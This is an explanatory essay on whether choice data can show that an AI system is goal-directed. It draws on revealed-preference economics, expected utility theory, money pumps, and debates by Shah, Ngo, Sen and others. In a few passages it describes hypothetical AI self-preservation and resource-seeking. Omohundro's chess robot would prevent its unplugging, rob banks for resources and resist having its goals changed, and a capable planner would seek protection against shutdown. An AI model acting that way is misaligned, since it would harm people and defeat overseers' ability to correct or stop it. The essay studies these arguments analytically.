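# Whether observed behavior can reveal if an AI system is goal-directed

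## What choices, preferences and goals are, and why the question arose

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what someone prefers from what they choose. Economists developed it from 1938 onwards to study shoppers. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence now use many of the same methods to try to determine, from what an AI system does, whether it pursues goals of its own, and which ones. But a single record of choices usually has several explanations. The system may have been aiming for a certain result, or for a certain way of reaching it, or it may have been following a fixed rule that involves no goal.

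### From choices to numbers

The evidence is choice data, a record of which option an agent took from which menu. A menu is the set of options open to the agent on one occasion. "Agent" here means anything that chooses, whether a person, a firm or a program. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as an apple above a pear.

The relation between preference and choice is contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a choice, while a view popular among economists treats it as only a disposition to choose. A person can choose one option over another without judging it better, as the economists Rubinstein and Salant illustrate in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008). Someone receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically,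 and picks A. An observer concludes that this person prefers A to B, but the person never read the files and likes whichever one is on top.

Rubinstein and Salant also imagine the chooser as a robot that takes in a menu and puts out an option. If the robot's choices fit a preference ordering, they write, this has no mental meaning and shows only that the choices do not depend on the procedure used to make them. A robot that takes *a* from the menu {*a*, *b*, *c*} but *b* from {*a*, *b*} does not meet this condition, because it would not end up with *a* if it first decided whether to take *c* and only then chose between the other two. They meant the robot as a contrast to people, whose well-being economists care about, but researchers studying AI systems are actually dealing with such a robot.

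Preferences form an ordering when they meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent ranks at least one of them as high as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.

If preference is just choice, an agent's preferences are automatically complete, because it has to choose something. Completeness is much less plausible if preference is a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. An experimenter who forced her to choose would still record a preference.

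When both conditions hold over a finite list of options, we can rank the options from worst to best and give higher numbers to the more preferred ones. Those numbers are a utility function. Only their order matters, so for an agent that ranks apple above pear above quince, we could use 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 7 and 1.

Gambles make it possible to measure how far apart the options lie. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a pear for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of an apple and a 1/4 chance of a quince. Put the quince at 0 and the apple at 1. The pear then belongs at 3/4, the average of the two prizes weighted by their chances. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this kind of measurement succeeds across the board. It takes completeness and transitivity over lotteries, plus two further conditions. Under continuity, if B lies between A and C in the ranking,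 some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Under independence, replacing a prize in a lottery with one the agent likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prizes are. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent ranks every lottery *L* by its expected utility,

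$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(o_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that *L* ends in outcome $o_k$. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

The theorem takes an agent's preferences as given and represents them with numbers. It does not supply or explain the preferences, and the agent need not calculate anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this in his 2017 introduction *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as a fixed budget allows. If the administrator succeeds, he will act as if every life had the same dollar price. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his behavior, and he may never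 have thought of a price at all.

Still, the four conditions rule out some preferences, and people often violate them. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which uses 100 numbered tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The second pair of options is the first pair with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in each option, so independence requires the same ranking in both cases, and no utility function over sums of money fits both answers.

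That verdict depends on the words "over sums of money". People who choose this way tend to say that winning nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for sure. If "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", the conflict disappears. Decision theorists use the word "individuation" for deciding which differences make two outcomes distinct. Preferences are coherent if they meet stated conditions such as transitivity, so their coherence always depends on the list of outcomes someone has drawn up.

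### Going in circles

The usual argument against breaking transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets one up with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No numbers assigned to the fruits can represent these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than itself.

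Suppose the agent starts with an apple and ten pennies and is willing to pay a penny for any fruit it likes better than the one it has.

1. A trader offers a quince for the apple and a penny. The agent prefers quince to apple, so it pays.
2. The trader offers a pear for the quince and a penny. The agent pays again.
3. The trader offers an apple for the pear and a penny. The agent pays a third time.

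The agent now has seven pennies and the apple it began with. After two more rounds, it has one penny. It preferred the result of each trade to what it had before, but if it values pennies at all, it is worse off than when it started. Any of the six strict orderings of the three fruits would have protected it from this trader, and nothing in the argument favors one ordering over the others.

The money pump works only under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent must be able to combine the goods with money, and however many swaps it has made, there must always be some payment small enough to make the next one worthwhile. The agent must also fail to look ahead. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an agent that foresees the whole series avoids the pump by making the first trade and refusing the second, though Gustafsson also constructs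 pumps that work on such agents. Whether these arguments oblige an agent to be coherent is a separate dispute.

### End states and histories

The fruit story also assumes that only the difference between the agent's starting and final holdings matters, not the trades in between. That seems reasonable for fruit, but not for much else.

Suppose a woman wins a chess tournament, either by outplaying everybody or by moving a piece undetected while her opponent is out of the room. The end state is the same in the respects people usually list, such as who has the trophy and whose name is in the club's records. The history, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions, is different. If she only wants to win, she has no reason to prefer one version to the other, but if she wants to win fairly, she strongly prefers the first. Wanting to win fairly may be called a process preference, which is a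 preference about how a result comes about. A record of tournaments in which she never had a chance to cheat would look the same whether or not she had this preference.

A preference over histories can also make a money pump harmless. AI Impacts' essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (March 2021) gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She ends up where she began with less money, and the airline might claim to have pumped her, but she doesn't mind because she was paying for the trip.

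An outcome is whatever a preference ranks, and authors differ on how much to include in it. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, which includes the route to an end state if the agent cares about the route. People who fear that an AI system will pursue some goal generally have only an end state in mind, such as a won game, a full bank account, or a server that nobody can switch off. A theorem about outcomes in the broader sense does not automatically support a prediction about end states, and much of the argument over AI goals is about whether that inference is justified.

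### What "goal-directed" means, and why it matters

There is no generally accepted definition of goal-directedness. An AI Impacts page, written mainly by Katja Grace, uses the term for behavior that intuitively looks goal-directed, such as acting similarly across situations and accruing resources. It contrasts this with a creature that flops about on the ground in pursuit of one exact history of flopping. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and one of the first to write on the subject, described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk). He argued that such a system will treat a barrier in its way as a problem to solve.

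The working idea of goal-directedness has roughly three parts: persistence, adjustment to obstacles, and sensitivity to consequences. A goal-directed delivery robot in an office, for example, keeps going after a failed attempt, finds another route when someone blocks the corridor, and stops when the recipient comes down to collect the parcel, because driving upstairs would no longer deliver anything. A machine that replays a fixed list of motor commands might make the same trip when nothing unexpected happens, and an observer who saw only such trips could not tell the two apart. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and it is visible mostly when circumstances change.

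Whether an AI system is goal-directed matters for AI risk because almost any goal tends to give a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, even by harmful means. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so preventing that is part of maximizing its expected utility. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks become useful. Nothing in the utility function counts against the harm this would do. The robot would also resist being made to care about checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess.

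Each of these steps relies on a utility function that ranks future results, in this case by games won. A robot whose utility function gave the highest value only to one exact sequence of motor commands would be just as coherent, but there would be no general reason to expect it to gather money. The prediction of danger therefore depends on what a system maximizes, not just on whether it maximizes something.

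### From shoppers to machines

Economists came to the problem through dissatisfaction with utility. In the nineteenth century, utility meant a quantity of felt pleasure. The historian of economics Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that by the 1930s most theorists had given up that idea and kept only a ranking of better and worse. Paul Samuelson thought this did not go far enough. In a 1938 paper in *Economica*, he argued that utility explained human behavior only in a circular sense, because economists could not observe it, and if they inferred it from purchases they could hardly use it to explain those purchases. He thought the newer theory had the same defect, since nobody could observe the rankings either. He proposed to start again from choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

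This left a rule of consistency. As Hands states it, if a person chooses A when B is available, that person chooses B only when A is not available. An economist can check this against a record of purchases without any opinion about the buyer's mind. The program had great influence, but most economists did not follow Samuelson in doing away with mental preferences. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson himself accepted by 1947 that the two approaches could complement each other.

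Writers on AI risk had no record of choices to study, because the systems they worried about did not exist yet. They hoped instead to use the theory to derive what such systems would do. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or else be open to exploitation. He said that markets and natural selection remove only those irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a machine able to rewrite itself would look for all of its irrationalities. Yudkowsky makes a more guarded claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A powerful machine may well fall short of perfect coherence, which usually takes too much computation, but it must look coherent to humans if they cannot see it defeating its own ends.

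*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) breaks this argument into premises: any agent that violates the four conditions can be exploited, and highly capable AI will not be exploitable, so it will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. The paper then adds a premise that earlier versions tended to leave unstated, that knowing this helps predict what the AI will do. This premise brings back the theory of revealed preference, because it assumes that maximizing expected utility narrows down behavior and that behavior can show which utilities the AI has.

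Four views about what choices reveal bear on whether behavior can show that an AI system is goal-directed. One is that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so finding a function that fits a system's behavior is no evidence that the system has a goal. The economist Amartya Sen held that we can't tell from choices alone whether they are consistent, because that depends on what the chooser is trying to do. Economists who work with purchase data maintain that consistency can be tested once the options are defined as bundles of goods with prices and a budget, and that real buyers sometimes fail the test. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it is the best way to predict what it does.

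## The view that any behavior fits some utility function

A short proof shows that any behavior maximizes some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah put this proof at the center of the debate about AI goals in his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, though he notes that others had given it before him. He was responding to an argument that many readers had taken from writers such as Yudkowsky, which says that a very capable AI system will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, that such maximizers are dangerous, and that very capable AI is therefore dangerous. Shah accepted the first step but denied that it supports the conclusion, because even a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility for some utility function, and nobody considers that robot dangerous.

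### Building the function from the behavior

The proof starts from a policy, a rule that specifies the action an agent would take next after every possible history. A policy contains far more than any observer could record, because choice data cover only the situations that came up. If every policy fits some utility function, so does every partial record of one.

The construction below uses $\pi$ for the policy, $h_t$ for everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $a_t$ for the action taken at that step.

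1. Let the outcomes be complete histories, including the agent's own actions.
2. Give a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy specifies, and 0 otherwise:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_t) \text{ at every step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

3. Compare policies. An agent that follows $\pi$ always ends up with a history worth 1, however the world responds. No history is worth more than 1, so no policy has a higher expected utility, and any policy with some chance of departing from $\pi$ along the way has a lower one.

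Step 3 works for any policy, even if the world is unpredictable. It's also stronger than it needs to be, because the function used here makes the agent's actual behavior better than any alternative. A function that gave every history the same number would make $\pi$ optimal too, but only by making every other policy optimal as well.

A robot that has two commands, twitch and rest, and runs for three steps can produce eight possible sequences. If it always twitches, a utility function that gives 1 to twitch-twitch-twitch and 0 to the other seven fits its behavior perfectly. If its motor jams at the third step, a different function that gives 1 to twitch-twitch-rest and 0 to the others fits just as well.

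If the robot also has a camera that registers whether someone is reaching for the plug, it still twitches regardless, so the utility function gives 1 to histories in which it keeps twitching as the hand approaches. Once unplugged, the robot takes no more actions, so the history still scores 1. The function therefore doesn't favor stopping the hand. A robot that got a point for every twitch would be different, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat.

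The difference between these two robots affects how to state the proof. In Shah's version, the robot gets utility at each step where its action matches the policy. This gives the same result as long as every run has the same length. But if someone can cut a run short, the robot may get more utility overall by departing from the policy once to protect what it would get later, in which case plain twitching is no longer optimal. Assigning utility to the history as a whole avoids this problem.

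Shah gives two more examples: an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table filled in at random. We can model both as expected utility maximizers, and there is no particular way to exploit either, but it is hard to see them as having preferences.

Shah doesn't think that intelligent agents, the kind people worry about, must have goals. The twitching robot seems stupid, but it might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and can work out how to bring about all sorts of results, without influencing the motors. He agrees that nobody would build such a thing. But in that case the reason to expect goals in AI systems is a fact about the people who build them, not a theorem about coherence.

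Shah explains how any behavior can fit some utility function even though people demonstrably violate some of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem's four conditions. Most of the conditions are about lotteries. If each action leads to one known history, there are no lotteries to choose between, and little remains except transitivity. We see the agent end up with one history and forgo the others, so we can rank that history first and all the others below it. This ranking contains no cycles, so it satisfies transitivity.

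As an intuitive check, Shah later suggested in a comment on the essay that sound arguments for AI danger should also apply in a deterministic universe that the AI can predict perfectly. In that universe, the theorem adds little beyond the requirement that an AI that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. He finds it incredible that anyone could derive a prediction of catastrophe from that requirement.

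In his account, the theorem provides a compact way to describe choices. A full list of pairwise choices among ten outcomes has 45 entries, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. With lotteries there are infinitely many pairs, but if the theorem's conditions hold, ten numbers are still enough to describe the choices. This shortens the description when the same few outcomes recur in different combinations, but not when the outcomes are whole histories and the function separates the agent's own behavior from everything else, because writing down that function means writing down the policy.

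### Telling outcomes apart

Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion earlier. In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier asked whether decision theory could serve as a theory of practical rationality for followers of David Hume, who held that no preference is irrational in itself. John Broome had argued in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that the moderate Humean position is untenable. A moderate Humean accepts any single preference but considers some combinations irrational, such as preferences that go in a circle.

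His example is a man called Maurice. Offered a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome. Between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering. That looks like a circle, but Maurice has an explanation. Staying home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly, and staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So "staying home" covers two outcomes, and his ranking from best to worst is:

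1. staying home, having turned down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying home, having turned down mountaineering

All three choices fit this ranking, and there is no circle in it.

Maurice's reason is fairly good, but the method works just as well with a bad reason or none. If we describe every option partly by what else was on the menu, no option appears on two different menus, so the choices can't be circular. Broome concluded that Humeans who let people care about any difference at all can't find fault with any pattern of actual choices. They must either accept that rationality places no limits on those choices or admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

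Dreier wanted to save the moderate position, but he agreed with Broome about behavior. Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. These choices don't show that the Y she turned down is the same as the Y she later took, because the occasions were at different times and may have differed in other ways that mattered to her.

Nobody can act on the preferences that could settle the question. For instance, it would help to know how Maurice ranks mountaineering against turning down Rome to stay home. But no one can offer him that choice, because if he stays home when the alternative is mountaineering, he has turned down mountaineering, not Rome.

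Dreier's remedy is to ask Maurice whether he cared, when he chose, what the alternative to staying home was. If he did, the two ways of staying home are different outcomes for him, and his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed that they form a circle, or noticed but doesn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying home, his preferences are irrational.

This gives the moderate Humean a standard that people can fail, but choices alone can't show whether they fail it. Two people who make the same choices can get opposite verdicts, depending on what they had in mind. Maurice's answer is also behavior of a kind, but it helps only if we already trust him to know his reasons and report them honestly. That is usually a fair assumption about a friend, but when an AI system's goals are in doubt, whether it knows its reasons and reports them honestly is part of what the investigator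 is trying to find out.

Some philosophers, including Broome, would restrict which differences between outcomes may count. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks there should be no such restrictions, and he gives probably the best defense of the view that any behavior fits some utility function. For Schwarz, expected utility theory is a general account of how to act on one's goals given what one knows, and it should not limit what those goals can be. An outcome then has to include everything the agent cares about, and people care about politeness, fairness and safety as well as goods and money. He sees no reason to treat a list of material goods as the natural description and anything richer as a redescription. For any behavior, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave exactly that way, and the behavior is surely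 a good means to that goal. So a fully general theory ought to fit every behavior.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), who are among the critics Schwarz has in mind, object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that splitting outcomes rescues the conditions only trivially. If no option appears on two menus, a condition relating choices from different menus holds because it has nothing to apply to. Schwarz doesn't deny this, and it isn't a problem for his purposes. But it is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use coherence as a test, because a condition that no behavior can violate can't separate systems with goals from systems without them.

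### World states and world trajectories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considered whether fixing in advance what counts as an outcome would make the conditions constrain behavior. He concluded that Shah was broadly right.

Ngo first notes that the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over outcomes of which only one can happen. Most of these preferences are hypothetical, and they can change once an outcome has occurred. For example, someone who has just won a million dollars will probably care less about other prizes. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what people will see a powerful system do over time. Connecting the conditions to this claim requires a definition of coherent behavior, and Ngo considers two.

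Under his first definition, an outcome is a world state, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Behavior is coherent if we can assign a fixed worth $u(s)$ to each state so that the agent always takes the best action available. The value of being in a state is its own worth plus the expected value of the best course of action from there:

$$V(s) = u(s) + \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right]$$

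where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$. Under his second definition, an outcome is a world trajectory, meaning a history of the whole universe, and behavior is coherent if it fits some utility function over trajectories.

His test case is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, though it could have stayed put each time. If outcomes are world states, paying for the first trip implies that San Jose is worth at least $50 more to the agent than San Francisco. The other two trips imply that Berkeley is worth at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley. Together, these imply that San Francisco is worth at least $150 more than itself, so no assignment of values to world states fits the agent's behavior.

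If outcomes are world trajectories, an agent that goes around in a circle still fits a utility function. The agent puts a higher value on trajectories in which it goes around in a circle, much like a traveler who pays for a round trip to Paris. Any other series of choices fits a utility function too, because there is always one that gives the highest value to exactly those trajectories in which the agent made those choices.

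So anyone who regards the $150 loop as incoherent must be assuming that the agent's preferences are about world states. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of trajectories, or to keep the same utility function over time. People's values do change, sometimes through blackmail or brain damage, but Ngo gives little weight to this second point because he expects a very capable system to protect its utility function.

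Ngo thinks it matters more that the world-state definition rules out sensible aims. An author might hope that her book will find at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether she succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Adding up a value for each year doesn't capture the aim either, because she fails if the book is read in only 999 of those years. Shah suggested another example to Ngo, a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo thinks almost everyone cares about trajectories to some extent, for instance when they follow moral rules. If a definition classes all such preferences as incoherent, there is no reason to expect a more intelligent system to lose them.

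The world-state definition also has the opposite defect. If every detail counts, it excludes no behavior either, because the agent never returns to the state it started in. When it gets back to San Francisco, it is older, it remembers the trip, and the sun has moved. If the new state is called San Francisco-prime, the sum shows only that San Francisco-prime is worth at least $150 more to the agent than San Francisco, which is not a contradiction.

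The natural response is to ignore small details, as we do all the time with people. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, I'd call that inconsistent, even though the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about such details, or about the exact pattern of static on a television screen. We also can't safely ignore memory. An agent that leaves a good place to inspect a bad one and then comes back has traveled in a loop, and if we ignore what it learned, we have to call its exploring incoherent.

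Ngo concludes that the claim that powerful agents look coherent is trivial unless we sort outcomes by the features humans consider important and leave out those that extend over time. The theorems don't support the non-trivial claim, because they don't favor that way of sorting over any other. He recommends giving up on formal coherence as a predictor of real behavior and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

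In a note at the top of the essay, Ngo writes that he stands by its broad thrust but is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful. In a 2021 comment on the AI Impacts essay about coherence and goal-directed behavior, he argued more generally that nobody had yet explained what coherently maximizing expected utility would amount to for an agent in the real world, and that a stronger argument that advanced AI will do so would not fill this gap. Neither the note nor the comment offers a better definition.

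### What a perfect fit is worth as evidence

Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), restates the argument in two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and some behavior is not goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed. Fernandez considers the argument technically sound, and it is hard to dispute.

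We can also put it in terms of probability. Let $F$ be the finding that some utility function fits a system's behavior. This finding is certain if the system has a goal and equally certain if it has none, so

$$\frac{P(\text{goal} \mid F)}{P(\text{no goal} \mid F)} = \frac{P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{no goal})}$$

An observer who gave a 30% chance that the system had a goal before finding the function should still say 30% afterwards.

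For the same reason, the finding isn't evidence that a system lacks a goal. A chess program that picks its moves to win also maximizes the function that gives 1 to only the moves it makes. The second description is useless, but it doesn't make the first one false. Shah never suggested that it did, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He also expects that a system maximizing an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write into a machine must be relatively simple.

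He does think that the usual fear of a slightly wrong utility function depends on a similar assumption. If the functions just assign each history a 1 or a 0, then one that mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe is slightly wrong, but no catastrophe follows. The fear makes sense for functions that are wrong about something large, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Those functions are a small, special group, and they are the ones that lead to goal-directed behavior.

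More data can still help. The construction works even for a complete policy, so no amount of observation will turn up a system that fits no utility function. But an observer can test whether a system's behavior fits a particular goal. Winning at chess, for example, is a goal we can write down before the game starts, and a program that keeps giving its queen away for nothing fits it badly. We can also block a system's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same result. Shah's proof doesn't determine the results of these tests. It is general because it allows any function over any histories and lets the function be chosen after the behavior is known. There is a separate dispute about how much an investigator gains by restricting the outcomes or changing the system's circumstances.

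Fernandez thinks the fitted function is a bad theory of the twitching robot for much the same reason. It doesn't let us predict anything, since we have to know what the robot does before we can say which consequences get a utility of 1. He compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Saying that a chess program is trying to win, by contrast, gives us some idea of what it will do in a position nobody has seen before. Fernandez develops this into a definition of goal-directedness based on prediction. Shah replied that this was compatible with his own essay, because he had wanted people to base their arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization.

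Fernandez also imagines receiving the robot's utility function in another form, as an extremely specific description of a world to bring about, with no mention of twitching. Someone who adopted that goal would want more computing power to work out which actions lead to that world, as accurate a model of the environment as possible, and protection against being switched off too early. So the same function can be a harmless summary of a twitching robot but dangerous to give to a capable planner. The difference is whether anything inside the system uses the function to select actions, which we can't determine just from the fact that the function fits the system's behavior.

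Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's essay about a year after it appeared. She agreed with its core argument but thought it missed Yudkowsky's point. As she reads him, coherence arguments assume that an agent is goal-directed and conclude that expected utility maximization is the correct model of it. Shah had refuted the reverse inference, from utility maximization to goals.

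Some of the original texts support Kosoy. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator wants to save lives from the outset, and Shah himself points out that Omohundro's argument also starts from systems that have goals. Shah accepts that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think. But he maintains that readers concluded the theorems imply goal-directed agents, whatever Yudkowsky intended, and that this belief needed correcting.

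Kosoy grants that her version of the claim is of little use on its own, because without further constraints almost nothing follows from the fact that an agent maximizes expected utility. She takes this as a sign that the theorems rest on the wrong assumptions for studying goal-directed behavior and that researchers should look for better ones. Her reading doesn't make the existing theorems any more useful for detecting goals, because they apply to a system only once we have assumed that it has a goal, which is what we want to find out about an unfamiliar AI system.

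## Sen's view that consistency cannot be judged from choices alone

Broome's Maurice avoids the charge of going in circles by explaining what he cares about. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks that every charge of inconsistency depends on some explanation of this kind. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that Samuelson's consistency rule, which was meant to do without preferences, seems reasonable only because we take people's choices to express their preferences. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he went further and called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He held that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

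### Two conditions and two counterexamples

Sen's examples concern two conditions on choices. The weaker one is contraction consistency, which economists also call Chernoff's condition or property α. If someone chooses an option from a large menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. With $C(S)$ for the option or options she chooses from menu $S$:

$$\text{if } S \subseteq T,\; x \in S \text{ and } x \in C(T), \text{ then } x \in C(S)$$

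A woman breaks this condition if she takes an apple when offered an apple, a pear or an orange, but takes a pear when offered only an apple or a pear. It is hard to see why removing the orange should change her choice.

The other condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference, a version of Samuelson's rule. Under this axiom, someone who chooses *x* and rejects *y* from one menu never chooses *y* from a menu that contains *x*. Anyone who breaks contraction consistency also breaks the weak axiom. People who always choose the best option according to a fixed ranking meet both conditions, so if someone breaks either one, no utility function over those options fits her choices.

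Sen's first example is a guest at a dinner party who likes apples but has good manners.

| What the guest can take | What he takes |
|---|---|
| apple A, nothing | nothing |
| apple A, apple B, nothing | apple A |

The guest takes apple A when the bowl also holds apple B but leaves it when the menu shrinks to apple A or nothing, which breaks contraction consistency. He also breaks the weak axiom, because he chooses apple A over nothing on one occasion and nothing over apple A on the other. The robot that Rubinstein and Salant imagined had the same pattern of choices. But the guest has a good reason: he thinks it is rude to take the last piece of fruit.

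The second example is an invitation from someone the chooser barely knows.

| What the acquaintance offers | What she does |
|---|---|
| tea, or she can stay home | goes to tea |
| tea, cocaine, or she can stay home | stays home |

This time she breaks contraction consistency by choosing to stay home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. She also breaks the weak axiom, since she chooses tea over home from one menu and home over tea from the other. She is reasonable because she learns something from the offer of cocaine about the company she would be keeping.

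Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish these two cases. We can't state the guest's rule without mentioning the menu, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the bowl. The woman wants to avoid the company of drug users, which has nothing to do with menus, but the menu changes her information. They trace examples like hers back to the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who in 1957 described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Offered steak or fish, he orders fish, but he switches to steak when the waiter adds that there are also frog's legs and snails, because he infers that only a good restaurant would serve those and that a good restaurant will cook steak well.

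The tea example is weaker evidence for Sen than the apple example because, as Baccelli (2013) observes in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, it depends on the order of the menus. If the acquaintance first offers tea or cocaine and then says that the cocaine has run out, the woman will probably stay home both times, since she still knows that the acquaintance uses cocaine. She then breaks neither condition. But a choice function, the formal object to which these conditions apply, assigns a choice to each menu and does not represent the order in which menus are offered.

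A change in her beliefs can also explain her choices, even if her utility function stays the same. Suppose tea in good company is worth 1 to her, staying home 0, and tea in bad company −1. If she initially thinks there is a 10% chance of bad company, tea has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she accepts. If the offer of cocaine raises her estimate to 90%, the expected utility of tea falls to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she declines. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest treating menu-dependent information in roughly this way, with "tea" standing for a different gamble on each occasion.

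Neither approach explains the guest's choices. He leaves the last apple whether he sees the full bowl before or after, and he learns nothing about apple A from the presence of apple B.

In another of Sen's examples, the meaning of an act depends on the menu. Under an authoritarian government, a reader buys the official newspaper when a dissident paper is also available. When the dissident paper is gone, he reads nothing, because he doesn't want anyone else to make the choice for him. Baccelli discusses a similar case, an ascetic who fasts when there is plenty to eat but eats the little there is when food is short. The ascetic most wants fasting to be his own decision. Given a choice between the two situations, he would take the one with plenty of food. Baccelli argues that his choices between menus therefore satisfy contraction consistency, even though his choices from menus don't.

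### Who does the choosing

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguished two meanings of the outcome of a choice. A culmination outcome is the end state alone, such as who has the apple when the party is over. A comprehensive outcome also includes the history of how the choice was made, such as who made it and what else was available.

Another example in that paper is a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't rush over and take it. The culmination outcome is the same either way, since she ends up in that chair. Her ranking of the chairs depends on whether she is the one choosing. Sen calls this chooser dependence, while the apple example shows menu dependence.

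Jullien's *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (2013) combines the two in a story about a dinner guest named Mike. When there are two apples on the plate, Mike takes one. When there is only one left, he leaves it. If the host hands him the last apple, he accepts. But when a drunk guest hands it to him while joking loudly about good manners, Mike is ashamed and declines. An observer who records only culmination outcomes will write down the same menu for all three encounters with the last apple: an apple or nothing. Mike takes the apple only when the host offers it, so he breaks the weak axiom even though no option was added or removed.

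Circumstances other than the menu and the chooser can also have this effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a customer who orders cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather. Nobody would call her inconsistent, but an observer who ignored the weather would see her make opposite choices from the same menu.

### Commitment

Sen lists several reasons someone like Mike might have for leaving the apple. He may want to protect his reputation, feel bound by a moral principle, expect to enjoy the apple less if people stare at him, or just be following a convention. These reasons can operate together and all fit the same record of choices, but they have different implications for his welfare. Mike is better off without the apple if embarrassment would spoil it for him, but if he leaves it on principle, he may knowingly be making himself worse off.

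Sen calls the second kind of motive commitment, which he introduced in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools* and contrasted with sympathy. A sympathetic person feels worse when others suffer, so helping them also improves her own state. A committed person acts because she thinks she ought to, even if she expects to be no better off, or worse off.

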